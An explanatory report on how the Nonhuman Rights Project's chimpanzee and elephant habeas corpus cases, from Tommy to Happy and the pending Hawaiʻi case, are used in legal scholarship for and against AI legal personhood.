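# How Nonhuman Rights Project litigation is cited in AI legal personhood scholarship

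## The chimpanzee and elephant cases and the earlier debate about AI

A legal person is an entity that the law treats as able to hold rights, duties or both. Every human being is a legal person, as are corporations and cities, but chimpanzees, elephants and computer programs so far are not in the United States. Since 2013 the Nonhuman Rights Project, a US nonprofit, has tried to change this for chimpanzees and elephants by asking state courts to free particular animals from cages, laboratories and zoos. No court has yet ordered a release. Scholars who write about the legal status of AI systems still cite the cases, some as evidence that only humans can be persons in their own right and others as evidence that the courts' reasons for that view are unsound.

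### Legal persons and habeas corpus

Lawyers divide legal persons into natural persons, who are human beings, and juridical persons, which are all other entities with legal rights and duties. American texts often call juridical persons artificial persons. The standard example is a corporation, which can own a building, sign a contract and lose a lawsuit, and does not need a mind to be a legal person.

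Animals fit badly into this scheme because they are not human, and judges tend to trace a corporation's status back to the humans in it. In *People ex rel. Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v Lavery*, the first full appellate opinion in the litigation, Peters (2014) described corporations as associations of human beings that bear duties in exchange for their rights. In *Matter of Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v Stanley*, the trial judge, Jaffe (2015), set out the Nonhuman Rights Project's reply that personhood is a legal fiction for corporations too, so a court can extend it to a chimpanzee for one purpose only. An AI system with a claim of its own would fall into the same gap between humans and corporations.

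The chimpanzee and elephant cases sought legal personhood only for habeas corpus, a court procedure for challenging unlawful detention. The detained person, or someone acting for that person, petitions a judge, who can order the custodian to justify the detention in court. If the custodian cannot, the detainee goes free. Jaffe lists New York cases in which the procedure was used for people other than prisoners, including cases about child custody, psychiatric patients and an elderly woman whose captors had allegedly hidden her from her family. The procedure appeals to an animal's lawyers because someone else can file on the detainee's behalf and because the New York statute makes it available to a "person" without defining the word.

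In Tommy's case, the Nonhuman Rights Project argued that the detention itself was unlawful, whatever the conditions. Its lawyer told the court that he was not accusing the owners of breaking any law on keeping wild animals, and the organization did not ask for better living conditions. People interested in the status of machines read these cases because they concern rights rather than welfare.

### Solum's two thought experiments

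The idea that a machine might become a legal person is older than this litigation. Lawrence Solum, an American law professor, published *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences* in the North Carolina Law Review in 1992. He thought no program of the day came close to raising the question in a real court. He used two imagined cases to test how philosophers' arguments about whether a machine could really think would work as legal arguments, where someone has to say what practical difference the answer makes.

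In Solum's first scenario, an AI serves as a trustee, managing property for the benefit of others on terms laid down by the person who set up the trust. At first a human trustee uses a program to help with investments. Then the program does so well that the human merely signs off on its choices. Finally someone sets up a trust, sees no point in paying for the signature, and names the AI as trustee. Solum considered two objections, one about responsibility and one about judgment. The first is that an AI that mismanaged the money would have no assets to pay damages. He answered that insurance could cover the loss. The second is that unforeseen circumstances may call for a moral or practical decision. He thought the law could restrict an AI to trusts simple enough for it, with a human taking over the hard decisions.

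In the second case, an AI claims constitutional rights, such as the Thirteenth Amendment's protection against involuntary servitude. This raises different objections: that the AI is not human, that it lacks something essential (a soul, consciousness, feelings, free will), or that it should belong to its maker because it was manufactured. Solum did not think any of these settled the matter in advance. He answered the ownership objection by pointing out that parents make children but do not own them. In response to the claim that an AI lacks something essential, he proposed that there would be very good reason to treat it as a person if it behaved in the right way and cognitive science confirmed that the processes behind its behavior were relatively similar to those of a human mind.

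Only the constitutional case resembles the animal litigation, because it concerns whether an entity has claims of its own. The trustee case concerns whether an entity can do a job that comes with duties. A New York statute does allow a pet to be the beneficiary of a trust, and Jaffe mentions this as a reason for the Nonhuman Rights Project's hopes in that state.

Solum's article came out twenty-one years before the first chimpanzee petition. Later writers connected the two debates, which draw on the same legal theory. Solum started from the jurist John Chipman Gray's definition of a legal person as a subject of rights and duties, and Peters cited the same definition against Tommy. The petitions also relied on expert testimony that a nonhuman mind works in ways similar to a human one, which is the kind of evidence Solum had said would matter for a machine.

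### The rulings from 2014 to 2025

In New York, the Supreme Court is the trial court, the Appellate Division hears appeals in four regional departments, and the Court of Appeals is the highest court. In December 2013, the Nonhuman Rights Project filed three nearly identical petitions in three counties on behalf of four chimpanzees. Tommy lived in a shed on a trailer sales lot, Kiko lived in a cement building on his owner's property, and Hercules and Leo were at Stony Brook University, where scientists used them to study locomotion. All three trial judges turned the petitions down before the other side had argued.

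Tommy's appeal came first. On 4 December 2014 the Third Department refused him habeas corpus, reasoning that a being that cannot bear legal duties, such as a chimpanzee, cannot hold legal rights. This report calls the decision the 2014 Tommy ruling and its reasoning the duties argument. Peters added that the Nonhuman Rights Project was free to ask the legislature for more protection.

A month later, on 2 January 2015, the New York Appellate Division, Fourth Department, ruled against Kiko for an unrelated reason in *Matter of the Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v Presti* (2015). The court found that the petition sought his transfer to a different facility, not his release, and held that habeas corpus does not cover a mere change in the conditions of confinement. The judges assumed for the sake of argument that Kiko might be a person but did not decide the point, so it is a misreading to cite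 the order as authority that chimpanzees are not persons.

The organization tried again in Manhattan on behalf of Hercules and Leo. Jaffe ordered the university's side to come to court and argue, which no judge had done before. On 29 July 2015 she denied the petition because she considered herself bound by the 2014 Tommy ruling. She called efforts to extend rights to chimpanzees understandable and wrote that "some day they may even succeed."

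The Nonhuman Rights Project then filed new petitions for the first two chimpanzees, for Tommy in December 2015 and for Kiko in January 2016. The New York Appellate Division, First Department, rejected both on 8 June 2017 in *In re the Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v. Lavery*. The court reasoned that the petitions repeated earlier ones without adding anything new, that chimpanzees are not persons under the habeas corpus statute, and that a transfer to a sanctuary is not a release.

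The organization asked the Court of Appeals to take the case, and the court declined on 8 May 2018. Judge Eugene Fahey agreed with that outcome because he would probably have rejected the petitions as repeats. But in a separate opinion in *Matter of Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v Lavery* (Fahey, 2018), he questioned the lower courts' reasons for excluding chimpanzees and stressed that declining to hear an appeal "is not a decision on the merits."

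By then the Nonhuman Rights Project had moved on to elephants. In August 2019, in *Nonhuman Rights Project v. R.W. Commerford & Sons*, the Connecticut Appellate Court rejected a petition for Beulah, Minnie and Karen, three elephants belonging to a traveling zoo. It held that elephants have no standing to bring a case, so nobody could bring one on their behalf. It too relied on their inability to bear duties. The same court rejected a follow-up petition in 2020, and that decision is sometimes cited instead.

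Happy, an elephant at the Bronx Zoo, got further in court than any animal before her. According to *The fight to free Happy*, a timeline by the petitioner, the Nonhuman Rights Project, a first order requiring the zoo to justify her confinement came in November 2018. A Bronx trial judge heard three days of argument in 2019 and 2020. The petitioner lost there and again on appeal, and the Court of Appeals heard the case in May 2022. On 14 June 2022, in *Nonhuman Rights Project v. Breheny* (the Happy ruling), the court held by 5 votes to 2 that habeas corpus protects the liberty of human beings and does not cover an elephant. Judges Jenny Rivera and Rowan Wilson wrote long dissents. Fahey had voted to take the case but retired before the argument. Happy stayed at the zoo and died there on 26 May 2026, aged 55.

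The Colorado Supreme Court followed in January 2025 with a ruling on five elephants at the Cheyenne Mountain Zoo. It held that the state's habeas corpus statute applies only to persons and that an elephant is not one. ABC News' *Can an elephant sue to leave a zoo?* reports that Justice Melissa Hart had raised a concern about people's pets at the argument and asked, "How do I know when it stops?"

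The eight decisions reached the same result on different grounds: the animal's lack of duties, its not being human, the wording of a statute, a repeated petition, or the wrong kind of request. Some of these grounds could apply to a machine, but the objection to moving an animal from a zoo to a sanctuary has no obvious counterpart for software.

### The pending case in Hawaiʻi

The newest case concerns Mari, 51, and Vaigai, 41, two Asian elephants at the Honolulu Zoo. The Nonhuman Rights Project petitioned for them in 2023, a trial court dismissed the petition in March 2024, and the state's Intermediate Court of Appeals upheld the dismissal on 28 January 2026. Hiraoka (2026), in *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v. City and County of Honolulu*, held that elephants are not "persons" under the state's habeas corpus statute, that the statute has replaced the older judge-made procedure, and that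 the older procedure was also only for persons. He cited a 1980 Hawaiʻi decision that a dolphin was not "any other person" for the purposes of a defense to theft. His two colleagues wrote separately. They did not dispute that elephants are intelligent, but they thought the ordinary meaning of "person" was plain and told the organization to take its case to the legislature.

In June the Hawaiʻi Supreme Court agreed to review that decision. It is the third state high court to hear one of the Nonhuman Rights Project's elephant cases, according to the organization's *Hawaiʻi Supreme Court Agrees to Hear Case Seeking Liberty for Elephants* (2026). Fahey, now retired, filed a supporting brief, *Brief of Amicus Curiae the Honorable Eugene M. Fahey* (2026), arguing that a right to bodily liberty need not depend on the capacity to bear duties and that the elephants deserve at least a hearing on the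 merits.

The court heard the argument on 9 November 2026 in a school theater, in front of about 500 high-school students. The organization's lawyer, Jake Davis, asked the court to declare the elephants eligible for a hearing on whether they can go free (Angarone, 2026, *Hawaiʻi Supreme Court Weighs Who Is Worthy Of Freedom From Captivity*), so a win would not by itself release them. The city's lawyer, Patricia Sendao, called the request "a sweeping pronouncement that fundamentally alters our laws regarding animal welfare" (blooloop, 2026, *Honolulu Zoo elephants seek legal right to "liberty" in Hawaii Supreme Court*). Coverage up to 12 November mentioned no ruling, and *The Hawaiʻi Supreme Court to decide on the rights of elephants* (Ladao, 2026) described the case as still undecided. If the court sides with the elephants, it will be the first state high court in the country to open habeas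 corpus to an animal.

### Precedent, persuasion and analogy

Writers on AI quote all of these texts, often side by side, though the texts carry very different weight in court.

A holding is the legal conclusion on which a court rests its result, and lower courts in the same state must follow it. When a New York trial judge's own department of the Appellate Division has not ruled on a question, the judge must follow another department's decision. Jaffe's department had not yet ruled on chimpanzees, so she followed the 2014 Tommy ruling, quoting an older New York opinion for the principle that a higher court prevails "not because it is wiser or better but because it is institutionally higher." She did not have to follow the Kiko order, because her own department had allowed habeas corpus for a transfer between institutions. In 2020 Alison Tuitt, the trial judge in Happy's case, also felt bound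 by the chimpanzee decisions. She found the arguments for moving Happy to a sanctuary extremely persuasive but "regretfully" ruled against Happy.

Courts do not have to follow dicta, which are remarks in a ruling that were not needed for its result. The 2017 ruling on Tommy and Kiko was hard to classify because the New York Appellate Division, First Department, said it could dispose of the petitions without reaching the merits, then discussed the merits at length. The same court settled the question in Happy's appeal, *Matter of Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v Breheny*, where it called its 2017 grounds "alternative holdings" and declined to overrule any of them. The distinction now matters less in New York because the state's highest court has since ruled in Happy's case, and that ruling binds every court below it. An AI article that presents the 2014 Tommy ruling as the final authority in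 New York is out of date.

Concurrences and dissents are not binding. The Fahey opinion, a concurrence to an order that decided nothing about chimpanzees, has almost no formal weight, and neither do the two dissents in Happy's case. Such opinions can still persuade. Tuitt agreed with Fahey that an animal like Happy is not merely a thing, although she ruled against Happy.

A court may find decisions from other states persuasive, but it does not have to follow them. Hiraoka cited decisions from New York, Colorado, Michigan and Connecticut as support for his ruling. A loss in one state therefore does not decide a case in another. In ABA Journal's *Animal Law*, Christopher Berry of the Nonhuman Rights Project notes that "every state has its own independent body of law."

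None of these courts heard a case about a machine or ruled on one. The 2014 Tommy ruling held that a chimpanzee is not a person for habeas corpus, a holding that covers one species and one procedure. Peters also remarked that habeas corpus relief had never gone to "any nonhuman entity," a category that includes AI systems. But she was describing past cases, and she added that the lack of precedent did not end the inquiry. The cases she cited for the remark about nonhuman entities involved corporations, which are legal persons but cannot use habeas corpus, so gaining personhood for one purpose does not bring every right.

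Writers who rely on the animal cases to argue for or against AI personhood are therefore arguing by analogy, so the court's reasoning must also apply to AI. Hiraoka's reading of the word "person" in one Hawaiʻi statute is of little use to them. The duties argument is much more useful because Peters put it in general terms.

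## Whether a being without legal duties can have rights

Peters made the duties argument in a case about a chimpanzee, but only one sentence of it covers what chimpanzees are unable to do. The rest is about what rights are and who can have them, so writers on AI can reuse it with few changes.

### The reasoning of the 2014 Tommy ruling

Courts have often extended habeas corpus to new situations, so Peters did not treat the lack of precedent as decisive. She based her refusal to extend it to Tommy on two reasons of principle.

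One argument comes from the social contract, in which people accept duties to each other in return for the protection of the law. Peters wrote that society extends rights "in exchange for an express or implied agreement" to submit to social responsibilities. Her main source was Richard Cupp, an American law professor who later filed a brief against the Nonhuman Rights Project. Cupp connects rights with moral agency, roughly the capacity to act on a judgment of right and wrong and to be held responsible for the result.

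The other reason is about the meaning of "person." Peters quoted Black's Law Dictionary, which defines a nonhuman person as an entity, such as a corporation, with the rights and duties of a human being. The dictionary quoted the jurist John Salmond, who defined a person as any being "capable of rights and duties." Corporations meet this definition because they take on duties along with their rights.

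Peters then wrote that, "needless to say," chimpanzees cannot bear legal duties, submit to social responsibilities or be held legally accountable for their actions. She cited nothing for this claim. She concluded that it was inappropriate to give chimpanzees rights such as the right to liberty, and that Tommy was not a person for the purposes of habeas corpus. The Nonhuman Rights Project later argued that chimpanzees punish group members who break the group's norms. The First Department replied in 2017 that the abilities claimed for chimpanzees do not amount to a capacity for legal duties.

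The dictionary argument is now much weaker. The Nonhuman Rights Project checked the quotation and found that Salmond had written "rights *or* duties," and the dictionary's editors promised a correction. Under that wording, a being with a single right is a legal person even if it has no duties, which legal theorists call the orthodox view. Peters still had some support, because Gray's definition uses "and." But she also quoted a Pennsylvania judge who wrote that legal personhood arises "not from the humanity of the subject" but from the law's assigning it rights and duties. If he was right, Tommy has no duties because the law has assigned him none, and a legislature could assign duties to a machine.

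### Infants and people in comas

Newborn babies and people in comas cannot answer for their actions, but they are legal persons, and someone else can seek habeas corpus for them. If a lack of legal duties disqualifies Tommy, a chimpanzee, from legal personhood, it ought to disqualify them too.

Peters conceded in a footnote that some people are less able to bear legal duties than others, but wrote that human beings "collectively" have a unique ability to bear them, so her decision took no rights away from any human. New York's highest court declined to hear Tommy's appeal in 2015, which left the footnote unreviewed. Two years later, the First Department gave a blunter version of this argument in *In re the Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc., on behalf of Tommy*, its ruling on the second round of petitions. The judges wrote that infants and comatose people are "still human beings, members of the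 human community."

This reply changes the test. In the body of her opinion, Peters asked whether Tommy could bear duties, but in the footnote she asked whether he belonged to a group that could. Anyone who relies on group membership has to explain why one group counts and not another. Tommy belonged to several groups with members who can bear duties, including primates and the residents of Gloversville, New York.

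A group of philosophers pressed this point in a brief to the state's highest court in February 2018. They argued that if "human community" means the species *Homo sapiens*, the judges had used a biological category to settle a legal question without explaining why biology should matter. If it means beings who depend on and respond to one another, they argued, Tommy and Kiko already belonged to it, because people had brought them in and decided what they ate and where they lived.

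The philosophers also disputed Peters's account of the social contract. Thomas Hobbes, John Locke and Jean-Jacques Rousseau all thought that people have rights before they make any contract. People enter the contract to protect some of those rights, and they give up others in the process. On this reading, the contract turns persons into citizens but cannot make anything a person, since only a person can agree to it. Some persons, such as infants, may be unable to agree to anything.

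The correction is fair as history, but it helps Tommy less than it seems to. The three philosophers were writing about the natural rights of human beings, and a court could accept the correction and still hold that habeas corpus, which is created by law, belongs only to those who share the law's burdens. The example of infants is a stronger objection to the duties argument, because it shows that being unable to bear duties is not enough to disqualify anyone. A defender of the argument can reply that infants will grow up to bear duties, but that does not cover someone who will never wake from a coma. A defender can also reply that nobody wants officials sorting human beings by ability, which is a good reason to protect every human but does not justify denying rights to a chimpanzee.

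### What writers on AI make of the ruling

Ehrett (2026) borrows most directly from the chimpanzee cases, in *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood*, a policy brief for the Institute for Family Studies, a US think tank. Ehrett, a lawyer and former Senate counsel, thinks AI systems are tools and would like courts to handle them under product liability law. As a fallback, he argues that if a court does compare AI systems to animals, courts' reasons for denying chimpanzees legal personhood also apply to AI, because it is "profoundly unclear" how a machine could bear duties or suffer legal consequences. He asks whether withdrawing a model from service would count as a death penalty, and whether a court could order retraining as a form of correction. He also doubts that a court could identify the defendant. A chatbot is an interface to a model that runs across many data centers, and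 it is not obvious whether the interface or the model did the harm.

Ehrett's account of the litigation needs some correcting. The reasoning he quotes comes from the 2017 ruling, the only one of the two he cites, and does not appear in the 2014 Tommy ruling. This matters little, because the 2017 judges repeated the duties argument. He also writes that the lawyers alleged mistreatment, but their complaint in Tommy's case was about the detention itself.

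Ehrett's description of the decisions as natural law arguments in all but name is harder to accept. In natural law, rights come from the nature of the being that holds them, whereas Peters wrote that society grants rights as its side of a bargain. Ehrett himself favors the older American view that government can violate a natural right such as free speech but cannot abolish it. On that view rights do not depend on a bargain, so Ehrett disagrees with Peters for the same reason the philosophers did.

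His practical doubts about punishing a machine would also count against corporations. Nobody can jail a corporation, so courts fine it or dissolve it. The law requires each corporation to register under its own name so that courts can identify which entity is responsible, and a legislature could require the same of an AI system. The difficulty of punishing a machine therefore differs from Peters's difficulty with Tommy, who could not have understood a legal duty even if the state had registered him.

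In *From Slaves to Synths*, Chesterman (2026), a law professor in Singapore, also opposes AI personhood, at least for now, but he doesn't rely on the duties argument. He reports that the courts rejected the chimpanzees' claims on the ground that rights presuppose duties. He adds that critics found this circular, since infants and comatose people have no duties and are still persons. His summary is close to the ruling but has two errors. He treats the decision as covering Kiko, whose own appeal failed on a different ground, and he writes that the courts acknowledged the animals' intelligence, when Peters only summarized what the experts had said about it.

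The word "circular" is also misplaced. Infants are a counterexample to the duties argument. The circular argument is the courts' reply that infants can have rights because they are human, since the case is about whether a being must be human to have rights.

Chesterman argues that most legal systems could create AI persons, but that none has to and all should hold off. He considers separately whether personhood would be useful and whether a machine deserves it. He thinks the main effect of personhood would be to help companies escape blame, and he sees no evidence that any AI system is conscious. He would reconsider if a machine demonstrably experienced the world, felt obligation and could explain why it acted as it did. Infants cannot explain their actions and probably cannot feel obligation, so his condition is open to the same objection he reports against the courts.

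A third use of the chimpanzee cases is indirect, through S. M. Solaiman's article *Legal personality of robots, corporations, idols and chimpanzees*, which is mainly about industrial robots and concludes that they cannot be persons. Bryson (2016), a computer scientist, credits him with explaining why corporations are legal persons while AI systems and chimpanzees are not. In her account, legal personhood developed to fit a system of justice, which needs ways to compel and compensate people, so a legal person has to know its rights and be able to claim them.

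The idols in Solaiman's title are a hard case for this requirement. Indian law treats some Hindu idols as legal persons that can own property and go to court. Because an idol cannot know or claim anything, human managers do so on its behalf. If a human representative can meet the requirement for an idol, it is hard to see why the Nonhuman Rights Project could not meet it for Tommy. The difference is that an idol can own property, so a court can take its land to pay a debt.

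Bryson adds that suffering is "incoherent" in a well-designed AI system, so punishment would have no effect on it. That may be true, but the problem with Tommy is nearly the opposite, because a chimpanzee can certainly suffer but cannot follow a statute, which an AI system can at least summarize. The law would exclude the two for different reasons, so a ruling about one is weak evidence about the other.

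### Machines that could pay damages

Supporters of AI personhood often start from duties. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most advanced robots "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause." The resolution did not change the law, and it was mainly about who pays when a robot hurts someone. Peters refused Tommy rights because Tommy could not take on duties, whereas such a robot would take on duties first and gain any rights later.

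Suppose an AI system, like the trustee Solum imagined, manages $500,000 for a child and has $200,000 of liability insurance, and the law lets it hold both the trust property and the policy in its own name. It breaches the terms of the trust and loses $80,000. A court orders it to repay the loss, and the insurer pays. Peters would have said that a corporation in the same position had borne a legal duty.

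Having money to pay for harm is not enough to bear a duty, though. A donor could set aside money for any harm Tommy did, and few people would say that Tommy had then taken on a duty. The AI trustee differs from Tommy because it can read the terms of the trust and act on them. That may not amount to moral agency in Cupp's sense, but a corporation has no moral agency either unless one counts the people who run it. Peters drew on Cupp's demanding idea of duty to explain why Tommy was not a legal person, but explained corporate personhood with a much less demanding idea that some machines could also satisfy.

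The usual answer is that this would leave everyone else worse off. If a self-driving car were a legal person, Chesterman writes, its manufacturer could tell an injured pedestrian to collect from the car, which may own nothing. He takes the point from a 2017 article by Bryson and two legal scholars, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant. Their cautionary example is the International Tin Council, through which a group of states tried to control the world price of tin. The price collapsed in 1985, and the council could not pay its debts. Its creditors sued the member states and lost in Britain's highest court because their contracts were only with the council.

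The same could happen to the child in the example. If the AI trustee loses $300,000, the insurance leaves the child $100,000 short. A human trustee would have to find the rest from savings or wages. The AI trustee has neither, and the company that built it can say that the debt belongs to someone else. Courts rarely make a corporation's owners pay its debts, and an AI system that runs without instructions may leave nobody obvious to hold responsible. Chesterman would rather require financial security for the harm AI systems may do. A legislature could make the company buy the $200,000 policy and keep the company liable for the rest, without creating a new legal person.

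This is a strong argument against making the AI trustee a person, but it differs from the one Peters made. She held that a chimpanzee is incapable of bearing duties. Bryson, Diamantis and Grant accept that a legislature could impose duties on a machine, but warn that humans would use the machine to get rid of their own duties. Moving Tommy to a sanctuary would not have let anyone escape a debt. The 2014 Tommy ruling does not discuss the danger of liability shields, so it is a mistake to cite it for that point.

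### Four cases and three tests

The sources so far contain three tests for who can be a legal person. Peters's definition requires both rights and duties, while Salmond's original wording requires only one or the other. Peters's footnote, which the First Department followed in 2017, requires membership in a community whose members normally bear duties. The table applies each test to an infant, a corporation, a chimpanzee and the insured AI trustee.

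| | Rights and duties | Rights or duties | Member of a duty-bearing community |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infant | No, because it cannot answer for its actions | Yes | Yes |
| Corporation | Yes | Yes | Yes, through the people in it |
| Chimpanzee | No | Yes, once the law grants it one right | No according to the courts, yes according to the philosophers |
| AI trustee | Yes, if following the trust's terms and paying for breaches is enough | Yes, since it holds property in its own name | No, if the community has to be human |

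Under the first test, the AI trustee is a person and the infant is not, a result no court would accept. A looser reading would count the infant as a person, because a baby who inherits a house owes property tax, which a guardian pays. But a guardian could pay a chimpanzee's bills in the same way, so that reading would also make Tommy a person.

All four can pass the second test, so it does little to help decide which of them to recognize as legal persons. A chimpanzee passes as soon as a court grants it a right, and the court in Tommy's case had to decide whether to grant one.

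Only the third test matches what the New York courts did, because it allows rights for the infant but not for the chimpanzee. It also excludes the AI trustee, however faithfully it performs its duties, because the trustee, though built by people, is not composed of them. The word "human" is essential to the test because, without it, a few thousand insured AI trustees would qualify as a community of their own in which bearing duties is normal.

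Ehrett relies on both versions of the argument. He objects that no machine could bear legal duties, then closes with Cupp's statement that human personhood rests on "being part of the human community." Engineering and insurance might someday overcome the objection about duties. But if personhood depends on belonging to the human community, they could never qualify a machine for it, and the machine's ability to bear duties is irrelevant.

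## Whether mental abilities or being human decides who is a person

The Nonhuman Rights Project mainly argues that a being with enough self-awareness and control over its own life has a right to liberty, whether or not it has duties or belongs to the human community. If that is correct, a machine with the same abilities would have the same claim.

### The evidence about elephants

In Happy's case, the Nonhuman Rights Project argued that the law protects liberty because people can choose how to live, and that elephants can choose too. Because courts should treat like cases alike, it argued, they should recognize an elephant's right to bodily liberty.

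The organization supported the second step with sworn statements from elephant scientists, which Chief Judge DiFiore summarized in the Happy ruling. The scientists said elephants are autonomous because they direct their behavior through "some non-observable, internal cognitive process" rather than simply reacting by reflex. They also credited elephants with self-awareness, long-term memory, intentional communication, problem solving and empathy, and nobody seriously disputed this. Happy herself had passed a common test of self-recognition in a 2006 experiment, when she used a mirror to find a mark that researchers had painted on her head.

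The two sides disagreed about what would be good for Happy. The zoo's chief veterinarian warned that moving her would cause her substantial stress, and the director said she had a history of not getting along with other elephants. The Nonhuman Rights Project's scientists described elephants in general and did not comment on Happy's circumstances. Its case therefore rested on traits that elephants share, and it did not allege that the zoo was cruel to her.

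### Fahey's objection to a species test

Fahey argued in 2018 that the chimpanzee rulings depended on species. He reasoned that if infants keep their rights because they are human, Tommy and Kiko lost only because they were not human. He accepted that every human being has intrinsic dignity but did not see why that should lower the standing of other highly intelligent species.

He wanted courts to ask whether a chimpanzee has the right to liberty that habeas corpus protects, rather than whether it fits the definition of a person. He thought the answer depends on what chimpanzees are like, and he listed evidence that they plan for the future, make tools, recognize themselves in mirrors, and show compassion and depression when a member of their community dies. He wrote that denying them any right to liberty treats them as things whose only value is their usefulness to others.

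*Insects, AI Systems, and the Future of Legal Personhood* (Sebo, 2025) describes Fahey's opinion as supporting the merits of the Nonhuman Rights Project's claims, which goes further than Fahey did. He said courts will eventually have to answer the question, and he conceded that a chimpanzee is arguably not a "person." He objected that the law offers only two categories, person and thing.

Fahey also proposed to judge by species, assessing "the intrinsic nature of chimpanzees as a species." That is reasonable for Tommy because chimpanzees share a biology, so what scientists learn from some of them is good evidence about the rest. AI systems have nothing equivalent, since two models from the same company can differ in design and training, and a finding about one may not hold for its successor.

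### The majority and the dissents in Happy's case

DiFiore rejected the autonomy argument. She wrote that habeas corpus protects the liberty of humans "because they are humans" with rights that the law already recognizes, so intelligence, autonomy and emotion do not determine who can use it. She repeated the duties argument and, like Peters, dismissed the comparison with corporations, adding that nobody can hold a corporation in custody.

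Much of DiFiore's opinion is about consequences. The zoo was complying with the law, and she reasoned that if Happy could challenge a lawful confinement, other animals could too, which would threaten farming, medical research, pet ownership and the use of service animals. She also argued that courts would have no standard for deciding which species qualify, who may sue for them or which confinements are unjust. In her reading, one dissent established only that elephants qualify and ants do not, leaving the status of dolphins, dogs, pigs and chickens unresolved.

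She also pointed out that nobody would accept an intelligence test for human beings, which is a problem for the autonomy argument. Its defenders can reply that autonomy is one basis for a right to liberty and being human is another, so no human has to pass a test. This reply is consistent, but by making it they concede that being human counts for something.

Judge Wilson, who dissented, declined to argue that Happy is a person, writing that "Happy is an elephant." He asked whether a confinement could ever be so cruel, and so contrary to an elephant's nature, that a court should be able to examine it. He thought the majority had confused the ability to confer rights with the ability to hold them, since humans regularly give animals rights even though elephants cannot give rights to humans. He wanted a judge to weigh the value of keeping Happy confined against the value of releasing her. DiFiore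 answered that habeas corpus is for deciding whether a detention is legal, not where the detainee would be better off.

Judge Rivera relied more directly on autonomy. Courts had used habeas corpus to free people who lacked full legal rights, and she saw no reason to refuse it to other autonomous beings because of their species. She objected that the majority never explained why only humans qualify. DiFiore replied that Rivera had left "autonomy" undefined and that the word could cover a vast number of species.

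The scientists' definition could also cover software. A chess program picks its moves through an internal process that its opponent cannot observe, and it does more than react by reflex, yet few people would call it a captive. The definition raises no such problem for elephants because everyone already agrees that they feel. DiFiore herself wrote that animals are "unquestionably" sentient, meaning able to have experiences such as pleasure and pain. The court therefore never had to decide how to prove that a being is conscious, which would be the first point of dispute in a case brought for an AI system.

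An AI system would fail under DiFiore's reasoning however capable it became, because she wrote that courts should not use habeas corpus to extend legal personhood "beyond living humans." Legislators in Idaho and Utah also appear to think that only members of *Homo sapiens* should be legal persons, according to *Legal Personhood of Potential People*. Wilson's approach is more open to machines in principle but hard to apply to them. A judge can consider how confinement affects an animal that evolved to roam, but a language model has no natural way of life to compare with its existence in a data center.

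### The slavery precedents

The most bitter disagreement in Happy's case was about slavery. The Nonhuman Rights Project cited *Somerset v. Stewart*, the 1772 English case that freed an enslaved man, and *Lemmon v. People*, in which New York's highest court upheld the freedom of enslaved people whose owners had brought them into the state. Both dissents also used the history of slavery. Wilson opened his dissent with Ota Benga, a Mbuti man whom the Bronx Zoo exhibited in its monkey house in 1906.

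Wilson made the narrow legal point that being owned cannot by itself rule out habeas corpus, because courts had heard petitions from enslaved people even though the law classed them as property. DiFiore called the argument "an odious comparison with concerning implications."

Critics say the comparison repeats an old racist association between Black people and animals, whatever the lawyers intend. They also say it proves little, because enslaved people were human beings whose personhood the law had wrongly denied, and freeing them did not extend habeas corpus to a new kind of being. The second objection does not refute Wilson's point about ownership. But DiFiore did not base her decision on ownership alone, so Happy needed more than that point to win.

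*The Ethics and Challenges of Legal Personhood for AI* (Forrest, 2024) draws on the same history but never cites the chimpanzee or elephant cases. Forrest, a former federal judge, begins with how American law withheld rights from Black people, Indigenous peoples and women while granting them to corporations. She infers that personhood can change and has never required a particular level of mental ability. She suggests that the debate over AI may come to look like an extension of earlier debates over who has rights.

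Her history shows that legislatures and courts can change who counts as a person, but it is less helpful as a reason to include AI. If personhood never depended on mental ability, a machine's mental ability is not an obvious reason to grant it. DiFiore could also use the same history to support her view, since a rule that protected every human being for being human would have forbidden slavery. Slaveholders also had ample evidence that the people they enslaved could think and suffer, whereas it is in doubt whether AI can.

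### What a sentient AI might be owed

Forrest uses an unusual definition of sentience for AI: the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, combined with the system's awareness of itself and its place in the world. She does not require that it feel pleasure or pain. When people cannot tell whether a system is sentient, she writes, "the ethical tie in that scenario should go to the AI."

Forrest then considers which rights might follow, including free speech, free association and protection from unreasonable searches. She would limit speech rights because an AI could otherwise flood the public with misinformation. A court-appointed guardian could bring a claim for the AI, as for a child, and argue that the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection to any "person" is broad enough to include an AI. Forrest expects resistance at the Supreme Court. If a sentient AI harmed someone, she would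 still have courts look for a responsible human at first.

Her definition makes the tie easier to reach than it was for Happy. A system could meet the definition without feeling anything, and it is then unclear what wrong the law would prevent. She also does not explain how much doubt counts as a tie.

### Sebo's rule for acting under uncertainty

Sebo, a philosopher at New York University, does quantify the doubt. He co-wrote *Chimpanzee Rights*, the 2018 book that grew out of the philosophers' brief for Tommy and Kiko, and he takes from it four theories of personhood: species, social contract, community and capacities. His article is therefore the most direct extension of the chimpanzee litigation to AI.

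Sebo's argument has three premises. The first is the orthodox view that having a single right or duty is enough to be a legal person. The second is that people should take account of any non-negligible risk of harm. Drunk driving, for example, is wrong even if a trip has only a one in a thousand chance of hurting someone, and Sebo treats that chance as high enough to count. The third is that many insects and some future AI systems have at least that chance of deserving legal rights for their own sakes. He concludes that if the law keeps only two categories, it should class these insects and AI systems as persons with at least minimal rights.

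He finds the species theory implausible. He argues that nobody needs a genetic test to confirm a right to life or liberty, because awareness of one's own thoughts, feelings and relationships is enough. Each of the other theories has a strict version that excludes some humans, such as infants, and a looser version that may include some nonhumans. For example, a strict capacities theory requires rational agency, while a looser one requires only the ability to feel pleasure or pain.

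To show how little his conclusion needs, Sebo works through estimates that he considers too skeptical. He gives the species theory a one in four chance of being right and gives each of the six other versions one in eight. He assumes that insects and AI systems have no chance of qualifying under the species theory or the strict versions, and a one in eight chance under each looser version. The total is

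3 × 1/8 × 1/8 = 3/64, or about 4.7%,

which he rounds to one in twenty. That is nearly fifty times his threshold. A skeptic who accepted his weights for the theories would have to put the chance of qualifying under the looser versions below 1 in 375 to escape the conclusion.

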